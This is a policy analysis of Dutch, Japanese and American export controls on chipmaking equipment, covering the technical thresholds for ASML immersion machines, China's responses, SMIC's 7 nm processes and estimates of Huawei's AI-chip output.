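The Dutch government set out its aims in a letter of 1 December 2022, so it did not invent them to justify the January understanding. Officials weigh each application against all three aims, considering the machine, its possible uses, the buyer and the destination. Only the aim about undesirable uses concerns weapons, so an official could object to a sale because the Netherlands might lose its technological lead, even if nobody suspected the buyer of working for an army. *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures*, a legal study, describes the Dutch decision as a response to an American request and stresses the aims of avoiding dependence and keeping the lead.

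European law limits a government's freedom to set its own export controls. A member state may add controls for reasons of public security or human rights, and a separate provision covers weapons of mass destruction. CSIS had expected the Dutch to use the weapons provision, and thought American officials kept mentioning China's nuclear programme partly to remind them of it. The Dutch cabinet instead used the broader ground of public security.

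The Dutch government published its rule, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. In the explanatory note, the government wrote that chips made with the listed tools "can make a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications", in the law firm Mayer Brown's (2023) translation, and can help to develop weapons of mass destruction, though it gave no example of such a weapon. It added that uncontrolled exports could have other significant long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies. It didn't describe these consequences, so they could include the worries about dependence and leadership.

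The list covers the more precise immersion machines and three kinds of tool for depositing thin films. It also covers pellicles, the membranes that keep dust off EUV masks, and the equipment to make them. Exporters also need a licence for related software, know-how and specially designed parts. They must name the recipient and end user, and customs can ask for the sales contract and an end-use statement.

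The government expected the paperwork to cost companies only €20,000 to €54,000 a year, with 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. The main cost to ASML and its customers comes from refused applications, and the government did not estimate that cost in the note.

Schreinemacher would have preferred to add the tools to the Wassenaar list, but she thought the chances were small because Russia could block any proposal. Other EU countries could copy the Dutch controls under a provision that none had used before. She doubted that many would do so quickly, since few have such tools.

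### Japan's 23 items

Japan announced export controls in March 2023 and planned to apply them from July. They cover 23 types of tool, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. These include machines for growing crystal layers, depositing films, etching, heating and cleaning wafers, and coating and inspecting masks, as well as lithography machines that use 193 nm light or more advanced technology. The controls directly affect Nikon, Tokyo Electron, Screen Holdings and Advantest, though the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, expected only a limited effect on Japanese companies' earnings.

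The Japanese government's legal basis was the opening article of its foreign trade law, which mentions "the maintenance of peace and security in Japan and in the international community". This wording is even less specific than the Dutch explanation. Nishimura also promised more public money for Rapidus, a company set up to develop advanced chip production in Japan.

Neither government mentioned China. Nishimura said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". When a member of the Dutch parliament asked why the March letter left China out, Schreinemacher (2023) replied that Dutch export control policy is country-neutral. The Dutch rule applies to every destination outside the EU, and the Japanese rule applies to all destinations. The new American tool controls of October 2023, by contrast, apply to China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes.

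CSIS thought the neutral wording was meant to make Chinese retaliation less likely. The wording also leaves officials to choose between buyers through licensing decisions that the public rarely sees, rather than in the published rule. An official in The Hague or Tokyo can approve a machine for Taiwan and refuse the same machine for Shanghai, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the reason was military.

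### How the 45-nanometre limit came to cover immersion machines

Before 2023 the international control list already had a limit that looks as if it should have caught immersion machines. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies* (2022), exporters need a licence for a lithography machine if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or if it can print features of 45 nm or less. ASML advertises 38 nm for its immersion machines. But officials apply the limit to a calculated "minimum resolvable feature size" (MRF), not to the advertised figure. The formula is the Rayleigh criterion with a fixed constant, K:

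MRF = wavelength × K / numerical aperture

The list set K at 0.35, and the EU did the same, as the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) confirms. For an immersion machine this gives

193 nm × 0.35 / 1.35 = 50.0 nm

The result is above 45 nm, so the list did not cover the machine. That is why Khan could write in 2021 that China's access to immersion machines was entirely uncontrolled.

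The Dutch regulation kept the limit of 45 nm but lowered K to 0.25:

193 nm × 0.25 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm

With the lower constant, the same machine now falls under the limit. A machine with 193 nm light used to need an aperture of at least 1.50 to meet the 45 nm test, which is more than ASML's immersion machines have, but now needs only 1.07. Dry machines still don't meet the test, because their aperture cannot exceed 1 and the formula gives them at least 48 nm.

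The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the same change in October 2023, lowering the constant in the American list from 0.35 to 0.25. The earlier value appears in an undated copy of the list in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*. When BIS explained the entry, it discussed how precisely the machines align patterns but did not mention the constant, although at 0.35 none of ASML's immersion machines would have met the 45 nm test.

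The lower constant is closer to what the machines can do, since the old formula made their resolution look 12 nm coarser than it is. Neither version of the formula accounts for multi-patterning. The limit is also unrelated to the 45 nm node that Khan and Flynn wrote about, although Che's *Updated US export controls could cover ASML's workhorse machine*, in the South China Morning Post, described the limit as a node.

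### The overlay limits

The new constant alone would have meant that every immersion machine ASML sells required a licence, so the governments exempted the less precise ones by adding a limit on overlay. Both governments use a value called dedicated chuck overlay, which measures how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one that it printed itself. The Dutch rule of 2023 applies to machines with a value of 1.50 nm or less. BIS added machines with values above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm.

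ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) identifies the models on each side of the Dutch line.

| Machine | Why the lists cover it | Licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Wavelength shorter than 193 nm | International list, before 2023 |
| Immersion, NXT:2000i and later | MRF of 45 nm or less, overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Dutch since September 2023 |
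| Immersion, NXT:1970i and 1980i | MRF of 45 nm or less, overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | American from November 2023, Dutch since September 2024 |
| Dry, 193 nm | Not covered, because the MRF is above 45 nm | None under these entries |

Overlay is a sensible measure for rules meant to prevent multi-patterning, which depends on it. ChinaTalk's *Lithography* explains that overlay separates machines suited to chips coarser than 28 nm from those that can make finer ones. Washington had so far set no limit on a machine's speed, which affects the cost of each chip but not how fine its features can be.

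The limit is less firm than it looks, because the overlay a fab achieves depends partly on how the fab uses its machines. ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce* describes how a fab can improve overlay by measuring the error after printing a pattern in the photoresist and, if the error is too large, stripping off the resist, recoating the wafer and repeating the exposure with corrections. More measurement also helps. Both take up machine time, so the fab needs more machines, which cost tens of millions of dollars each. A fab with enough money can therefore make up for some of the precision it loses by being barred from buying better machines.

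### The American rule of October 2023

BIS announced its rule on 17 October 2023, and most of it took effect a month later. The rule also cut the de minimis threshold to zero for machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, which the Dutch rule left out, so any controlled American parts bring such a machine under American law. The 25% threshold had kept American officials from blocking ASML's EUV sale to SMIC themselves.

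Van Gerven (2023) wrote in *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government* that Washington was restricting ASML's sales more than the Dutch government was prepared to. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) wrote in *All In* that the United States was asserting itself as the de facto regulator of the world's chip industry. Schreinemacher reacted mildly. According to Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels*, she told members of parliament that the Netherlands had objected in broad terms but that the United States was free to act on its own security analysis. She did not think Washington had acted for economic reasons. She was willing to raise the matter in Brussels but warned that some member states did not want to discuss it.

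BIS said it had used a "scalpel approach" and had determined that, with limited exceptions, the newly listed tools were used only for chips at 16/14 nm or finer or chips with non-planar transistors. This describes the 1980i series poorly. ASML launched one version, the 1980Di, in 2015, and Che reported that many Chinese fabs relied on it for both older and advanced chips. If China lost the machine and had no local substitute, the effect on both kinds of production would be "huge", according to a Counterpoint analyst quoted in Che and Cao's *How the latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link*.

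In practice the restriction was much narrower. ASML's chief executive, Wennink, told investors that it would apply to the 1980Di only where a fab used it for advanced chips, which meant a handful of Chinese plants. After further talks with American officials, ASML confirmed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the rule affected only a limited number of advanced plants.

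Whether ASML could sell a 1980Di therefore depended on which fab it was going to. One commenter warned BIS that Chinese foundries might resell a whole production line to a company that makes military products. BIS replied that such a transfer already needed its permission, and that toolmakers usually have staff on site who help run the machines. Those staff would probably notice if a machine disappeared, but they are less likely to know where its chips end up.

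### The Hague takes over the remaining licences

For about ten months, ASML needed Dutch licences for the 2000i and its successors, and American licences for 1970i and 1980i machines bound for certain plants. Under the Dutch regulation, the minister may withdraw a licence already granted for reasons of foreign or security policy. Around the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for shipping NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, which affected a small number of customers in China.

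Geoffrey van Leeuwen, who followed Schreinemacher as trade minister, was more explicit about China. In a note quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government minister talks about China's military advantage*, he wrote that China was using foreign expertise, including Dutch lithography, to become self-sufficient in military technology. He wanted licensing decisions to focus on the risk of undesirable end use. His government had nonetheless approved several licences for advanced tools.

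On 6 September 2024 the Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, extended the country's export licence requirement to ASML's 1970i and 1980i lithography machines. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), she cited security and said that technological advances had made exporting these machines riskier. Fabs can use both models with multi-patterning to make 7 nm-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*.

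Klever's decision also moved licensing from Washington to The Hague. BIS had written an exception into its zero threshold, so ASML no longer had to apply to Washington once the Dutch required a licence for the same machines. Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* interprets the step as a bid for independence, while noting that the new Dutch controls were almost identical to the American ones. The Netherlands regained the decision by adopting the American limit, and how much control this gives it depends on whether Washington would accept Dutch approvals it disliked, since BIS can rewrite its exception. In 2026, Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* still described ASML's immersion exports to China as only partly restricted.

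Klever announced a further extension in January 2025. It covers measuring and inspection equipment, according to Techzine's *Netherlands further tightens export restrictions on chip equipment*, and took effect on 1 April. The Dutch government's official announcement, *Klever* (2025), says that this is not an export ban and that officials will decide case by case. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* reported that, according to people familiar with the measures, they closely matched American policy. A technical argument for the measures is that fabs use measurement to improve overlay, so a limit on the precision of lithography machines is easier to get around if measuring tools are freely available.

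### Buying before the rules took effect

Chinese chipmakers had already rushed to buy tools before the American rule of October 2022, and the Dutch then gave them a long warning. The Dutch regulation took effect seven months after the January understanding and almost six months after Schreinemacher's letter. In the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), she said companies needed time to adapt, but the delay also gave Chinese fabs time to take delivery of machines that did not yet need a Dutch licence.

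China's share of the immersion machines that ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, according to the House committee's figures. ASML's forecast that China would provide only about 20% of its total sales in 2026 deserves some caution, because the company had also expected 20% for 2025 and the share was 33%. *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*, which reported the forecast for 2025, puts China at about half of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2024.

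The figures are consistent with stockpiling but do not prove it. The largest rise in China's share of immersion machines came in 2024, when exporters already needed a Dutch licence for the 2000i and its successors. Much of the growth was therefore probably in the 1970i and 1980i, which most Chinese fabs could still buy. Some fabs may have feared that the next rule would cover those models, as it did in September 2024. Others were presumably adding capacity for older chips, which neither Washington nor The Hague was trying to prevent. China's share also rises when customers elsewhere buy fewer machines.

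Whatever the motive, a delay before enforcement weakens the policy. The licence requirement applies to exports, so a machine that arrived in August 2023 stays in the fab and can be used for years.

### Beijing's objections and countermeasures

China's embassy in The Hague called the June 2023 regulation an "abuse of export control measures" (DutchNews.nl, 2023). It said the decision would violate the legitimate rights of Chinese companies, cause losses to Dutch ones and destabilise global supply chains. When the Dutch extended their controls in September 2024, China's commerce ministry blamed Washington, accusing it of coercing other countries "to maintain its global hegemony", according to *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* (van Gerven, 2024).

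China also challenged the American controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) by requesting consultations, the first stage of a dispute. China argued, in a passage quoted by CSIS, that the controls served to preserve "the United States' edge in technology sectors" and were "discriminatory and disguised trade restrictions". In April 2023 Chinese officials asked a WTO council to monitor the arrangement between the three countries and urged those countries to notify the WTO of their plans.

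The Dutch government's own list of aims partly supports this case, because it includes technological leadership. The charge of coercion also has some basis, since by September 2024 American law already applied to the 1970i and 1980i regardless of what the Dutch government decided. But American pressure does not make the military concern false, and none of these statements addresses the evidence that Chinese fabs do work for the army. The United States can also invoke the WTO's exception for essential security. The complaint of discrimination fits the American rules, which name their destinations, better than the Dutch and Japanese ones.

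American regulators partly agreed with Beijing about supply chains. Companies told BIS that the October 2022 rule had caused disruption and delays, and BIS acknowledged "unintended consequences". In October 2023 it gave toolmakers in the United States and allied countries until the end of 2025 to find new sources for less sensitive parts they had been buying in China and other embargoed countries.

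In March 2023 the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, told a Dutch newspaper that "China won't just swallow this". CSIS observed that spring that Beijing had so far chosen inexpensive and effective countermeasures over imposing export controls of its own. Beijing had withheld approval for mergers of American chip companies and opened a cybersecurity review of Micron.

In July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its regulation, China's commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences from 1 August. Like the Dutch and the Japanese, it cited security and named no country. It banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. In 2021, Khan had mentioned gallium as a possible target.

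Beijing treated the Netherlands less harshly than Tan's warning suggested. OSW, a think tank in Warsaw, attributes this to China's continued need for Dutch machines. After the new controls, China tried harder to dominate the world market for older chips, and its fabs could not make those without ASML.

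## Huawei's 7-nanometre chips, printed on older machines

The immersion machines that Chinese fabs bought to make older chips can also print much newer ones, but each wafer takes more time and money. SMIC showed this in stages, and outsiders learned of each stage by buying a product and taking it apart.

The first product was a bitcoin miner, and TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported in July 2022 that SMIC appeared to have used 7 nm technology for its processor. SMIC had been shipping such chips since 2021, mainly for niche products, according to Table.Media's *SMIC makes significant progress* (2022). A mining chip repeats one small calculation across its surface and needs little memory, so a fab can sell one before it can make a full processor. TechInsights thought SMIC might be on its way to a "true 7nm process" with dense logic and memory.

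SMIC had therefore passed the 10 nm "redline" of December 2020 within about a year. But TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* noted that such research takes years and SMIC had been working on 7 nm for a long time. That makes the mining chip poor evidence of the effect of controls that had only just begun.

Huawei's return to advanced phone chips attracted far more attention. The company had been one of TSMC's largest customers until late 2020, when American rules ended the relationship. Huawei then used Qualcomm processors in its best phones, but export controls limited it to versions without 5G, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

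In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. Its specifications mentioned satellite calls but not the processor's power, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). TechInsights took the phone apart and found the Kirin 9000s, a processor with a built-in 5G modem that SMIC had made with its second-generation 7 nm process, N+2. TSMC and Intel had both made 7 nm chips without EUV, James explained in *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, so journalists and politicians were wrong to suppose that such chips require it. Production takes longer without EUV, though, and yields are probably lower.

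The two teardowns showed that a Chinese fab could make the kind of processor that Washington had been trying to keep out of its reach. They are not evidence of military use, because Bitcoin miners and phones are civilian goods.

### Reaching 7 nm layer by layer

A chip's wires lie in layers, with the finest at the bottom, next to the transistors. Only the lowest layers need multi-patterning. Ahmad and Wagner measured these layers in a newer Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes with a third version of its process, N+3. The N+2 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

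| Wire layer, from the bottom | Pitch in N+2 | Pitch in N+3 | Method in N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | Pitch halved twice |
| Second | 42 nm | 38 nm | Pitch halved once |
| Third | 42 nm | 40 nm | Pitch halved once |
| Fourth | 44 nm | 44 nm | Pitch halved once |
| Fifth to seventh | not given | 80–82 nm | Single exposure |

In SMIC's N+2 process, none of the four lowest wire layers has a pitch below 38 nm, the limit of an immersion machine with one round of pitch halving. The finest wires in N+3 are closer together than that, so SMIC had to halve their pitch a second time.

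The fins of the N+3 transistors are finer still. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints scaffolding lines 128 nm apart, which is easy for an immersion machine, and halves the pitch twice:

128 nm / 2 / 2 = 32 nm

heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes SMIC as exposing single layers up to four times. If the spacing comes from deposited films, however, the extra exposures serve only to cut the lines.

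Losses compound with each added step. Fabs keep their actual loss rates secret, but if each step spoiled 1% of the chips, 45% would survive 80 steps and only 33% would survive 110. The finest layer also becomes harder to control. In the Kirin 9030, the wires in that layer vary from 21.5 to 24 nm in width, and their trenches taper more than those in the layers above, though the taper is partly by design.

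Yield, the share of chips that work, also depends on size. A speck of dust ruins one chip whether that chip is large or small, so a wafer of large chips loses more of its area. Epoch AI, a research institute, illustrates this with a Kirin phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these work, the yield of a larger chip with the same density of defects is

yield = 0.70^(area / 137)

For an 800 mm² chip this gives 12%. Huawei's Ascend AI processors contain two large pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. The same formula gives 18% for an Ascend 910C die, at about 665 mm², and 35% for a die from the newer Ascend 950, at about 400 mm². Epoch thinks Huawei chose the smaller dies for this reason. SMIC's early preference for phone chips also made sense, because they wasted much less of each wafer.

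### From 7 nm towards 5 nm

By late 2025 some observers suspected that SMIC had reached 5 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that the Kirin 9030 was made with an extended version of SMIC's 7 nm process and was much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm chips.

Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV for some layers. SMIC made up for the lack of EUV with tighter multi-patterning and more compact circuit layouts.

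This density has not made Huawei's chips competitive. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026) compares the Kirin 9030's performance to that of flagship phone chips from about three years earlier. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, making it more than five times as efficient. Part of this gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's process.

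They think a successor process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process. SMIC would probably have to halve the pitch twice on more layers, and would have less room for error on each. In an American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%, or one usable chip in five.

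Khan and Flynn's forecast that China would not get beyond 7 nm without EUV had not clearly failed by mid-2026, though SMIC's N+3 process comes close to disproving it.

According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group because the government told it to. Sanctions on SMIC alone will therefore have less effect. The transfer is also an example of Beijing making a chipmaker act against its own commercial interest, as American officials fear it would do for the army.

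### What 90 immersion machines could print

Fedasiuk and Torres estimated how many advanced chips China's older machines could make. They started from the 129 immersion machines that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024. Chinese buyers took 70%, or about 90 machines, worth roughly $5–7 billion. Most were of the 1980Fi type, which processes 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, a machine that never stopped would make

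275 × 24 × 365 = 2.4 million passes a year

and 90 machines would make about 216 million.

If the 80 or so lithography steps of a 7 nm wafer already include the repeated exposures of its most critical layers, the machines could handle about 2.7 million wafers a year. If they don't, and a dozen of the steps each need four exposures, each wafer needs 68 + 12 × 4 = 116 passes, and capacity falls to about 1.9 million wafers a year.

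Fedasiuk and Torres write of "several million" wafers, which is at or above the top of this range. Fabs can move coarser layers to dry machines, which would raise the figure, but downtime for repairs and adjustments would lower it.

Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 two-die processors. The number of wafers needed depends on die size. The table assumes a 20% yield, 116 passes per wafer and machines that never stop. It allows for incomplete dies at the wafer's edge.

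| | 400 mm² die (Ascend 950) | 665 mm² die (Ascend 910C) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dies per wafer | about 143 | about 80 |
| Working dies per wafer | about 29 | about 16 |
| Wafers for 1.6 million dies | about 56,000 | about 100,000 |
| Immersion machines needed | about 3 | about 5 |

Huawei would need 2–5% of the theoretical capacity of the machines bought in 2024. Even if real machines completed only half the theoretical number of passes, ten machines would be enough. China already has several hundred DUV machines.

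This doesn't mean that China could immediately make twenty times as many AI chips, because many of the 90 machines went to fabs that make memory or older logic chips, and an advanced fab also needs etching, deposition and inspection tools in proportion. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or about 720,000 a year. Huawei's 1.6 million dies would take 8–14% of that, so the conclusion holds even with this more cautious estimate.

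Huawei is also adding its own fabs. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and not all of its fabs were under export controls. Huawei's output was low in 2026, but not because of lithography.

### Memory as the tighter limit

AI processors have to receive data as fast as they can compute, so the best ones sit next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with thousands of fine connections to the processor. China was only beginning to make HBM in quantity.

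In September 2025 Patel and colleagues called high-bandwidth memory the bottleneck. They expected China's leading memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for some 250,000 Ascend 910C processors at eight stacks each. They predicted that without more foreign memory Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips that year.

Huawei found ways around part of the shortage. Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million processors, nearly twice as many as in 2025.

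| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The figure for processors with Chinese HBM nearly matches Patel's forecast. The total is higher mainly because Huawei designed the 950PR for work that depends less on fast memory, namely reading a user's prompt before the model starts to answer. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but they make up a small part of the total.

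Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The admission confirms a shortage but does not establish what caused it.

Many of the dies in Huawei's AI chips were not made in China. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, according to Patel and colleagues, and these sustained its production through 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers through another company, Sophgo. Huawei's phones were therefore better evidence of what older machines could do than its AI chips were. The American government expected 200,000 AI chips from Huawei in 2025. That figure looks far too low as a measure of supply, since Patel and colleagues put shipments at 805,000, including chips with TSMC dies.

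Even 1.5 million processors are few by American standards. Epoch estimates that they are equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. It expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the year Huawei makes those processors, which would put Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's. IAPS estimates China's domestic production at 1–2% of American companies' production.

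Lithography will probably matter more again later in the decade. In 2026 Nvidia had access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers could supply to Huawei. Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from about 3 times to 9 times, partly because TSMC can print twice as many transistors in the same area. If Huawei responded by using more silicon per gigabyte of memory, it would need more of SMIC's wafers.

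Huawei also plans to stack two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It reports that this raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%, counted per area of the package, but it does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Most of the tools for bonding the layers are outside the export controls, so the method offers a partial way around the ban on EUV. But large, hot AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. If 12% of 800 mm² dies work, only about 1% of two-die stacks will have two working dies, unless the fab tests the dies before stacking them.

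### The rule of December 2024

US export controls caused part of the memory shortage. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on advanced HBM, with full compliance due by 31 December. The press had reported the plans months earlier. Between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, enough for about 875,000 Ascend 910Cs. China's total stock reached 13 million stacks. By the time the rule took effect, Huawei had enough memory for well over a year of production, so the shortage was expected to worsen in 2026, when the stock would run out.

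BIS also restricted more chipmaking tools, including some that fabs use for both old and new chips. Another provision covered software that could unlock DUV machines for multi-patterning. This closed a gap, because a machine's software affects how precisely it can align repeated patterns. Fedasiuk and Torres considered these provisions "meaningful speed bumps" but not enough, since Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own ways to make 7 nm chips on ASML's older equipment.

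The rule also applied the foreign direct product principle to chipmaking tools. This would give Washington control over nearly the whole industry, but the rule exempts Japanese and Dutch companies because their governments have their own controls.

The exemption avoids a dispute with the two allies whose help matters most, but it leaves gaps. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often match a new American control six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese fabs time to stockpile. They add that neither country has matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted tool could reach China through a third country. BIS also left CXMT off the Entity List, though CXMT was the company most likely to replace the foreign memory.

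### What people concluded from the chips

Beijing's supporters say the chips prove that the controls failed. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a November 2026 article in the state-run Global Times, cites observers who call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whether Washington tightens its rules or relaxes them. SMIC had just reported record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China. But the company attributed the better-than-expected result to products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which fabs mostly make with older processes. The record revenue shows strong Chinese demand but is weak evidence of progress at 7 nm.

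IAPS and Epoch draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the small volumes. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM for all of SMIC's advanced capacity, but only about 300,000 with Chinese memory alone. This estimate comes from a model, and Huawei's use of other memory has since narrowed the gap. The estimate is still convincing evidence that the controls have deprived China's AI companies of a great deal of computing power.

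Limited production volume is less of an obstacle to military use, which may require only a few thousand processors. At a yield of 20%, a thousand wafers give more than 28,000 working dies the size of the Ascend 950's. SMIC could process that many wafers in about half a day at its estimated 2026 capacity. Controls that limit volume are therefore much more reliable at slowing China's AI industry than at keeping advanced chips out of weapons programmes.

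A third group thinks the controls work but cover too little. ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* presents the argument that Huawei could get millions of Ascend chips even at a "paltry 20%" yield because the West keeps selling SMIC leading-edge equipment. The wafer arithmetic supports this for the dies, but it also weakens the case for an urgent ban, since China already owns more than enough immersion machines for Huawei's 2026 target. A ban on new machines would limit growth in later years, once memory is easier to get.

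### Regulating machines by what they can do

Fedasiuk and Torres want Congress to base the rules on what a lithography machine can physically do, rather than on its buyer and declared use. BIS would set thresholds for wavelength, aperture, overlay and immersion. Any machine good enough to make near-frontier chips would face a presumption of denial throughout China, whoever ordered it. Fedasiuk and Torres would also restrict repairs, as would a bill now before Congress.

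The proposal would spare BIS from having to find out what a fab really makes or prove that an exporter knew. A fab that says it needs a machine for 28 nm chips may be telling the truth and still change its plans a year later.

Fedasiuk and Torres's proposal is less of a departure than they suggest, because the Dutch and American lists already define immersion machines by resolution and overlay. The main gap is the 1980i series, which Washington restricted only for fabs that make advanced chips. To close it, a government would have to refuse the machine to every Chinese fab, including those that use it for car and appliance chips. Fedasiuk and Torres say their thresholds would spare some DUV machines, but not where they would draw the line among machines that fabs use for both 7 nm and 28 nm chips.

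They would also control vital components, so that Chinese companies could not import the parts separately and assemble the machines at home. They would start with complete machines, though, because these are much harder to build than to buy. They accept that ASML, whose sales to China came to nearly $12 billion in 2024, would lose revenue, that the Dutch would object and that China would probably retaliate. If diplomacy failed, they would have Washington extend the foreign direct product rule to allied lithography machines, on the legal basis that the machines contain American light sources. That would end the exemption that had kept the allies cooperative.

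They cite an immersion machine designed for 28 nm, which SMIC has been testing for 7 nm production, to show that buyers can repurpose a machine meant for older chips. But this machine is Chinese-made, so no export control applies to it.

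## China's own lithography machines and the argument that refusal speeds them up

Toolmakers who oppose export controls argue that the controls encourage products like the Chinese immersion machine in SMIC's tests. If ASML is barred from selling to Chinese fabs, they say, Chinese companies will learn to build the machines themselves, and ASML will lose its customers in China and eventually its lead. The strength of this argument depends on how good the Chinese machines are and whether China would have built them anyway.

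### Immersion machines from Shanghai

The machine tested at SMIC comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up that grew out of the toolmaker SiCarrier. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) dates the tests from September 2025. It cites the Financial Times, which compared the machine with the NXT:1950i, an ASML model more than 15 years old.

In July 2026 an anonymous source told Reuters that China had begun to mass-produce immersion machines. The maker is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital and no website, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna has taken in engineers from Yuliangsheng, which shares its address, and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's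 leading lithography company. The reported plan is for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, which stretches the term "mass production". ASML's shares fell 8% on the news.

SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT are the expected buyers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. The fabs will first test whether the machines work on a production line.

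Aishengna has not published figures for overlay or speed. Tom's Hardware reports that the machine can make 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with multi-patterning, but nobody can judge the 7 nm claim without knowing the overlay. Analysts at JP Morgan wrote that what matters in mass production is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs".

Twenty machines a year would be less than a quarter of the 90 or so that China bought from ASML in 2024. But if Aishengna's machines were as fast and precise as ASML's, its first five could in theory print all the AI dies that Huawei reportedly wanted in 2026. The missing figures for speed and precision would show whether the project is militarily and commercially important yet.

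The machines also depend on foreign parts. Many critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output of 2026 to delays at suppliers. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from the German firm Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both statements are true, the lenses reached Yuliangsheng indirectly, and it would be hard to get enough lenses for 20 machines a year that way.

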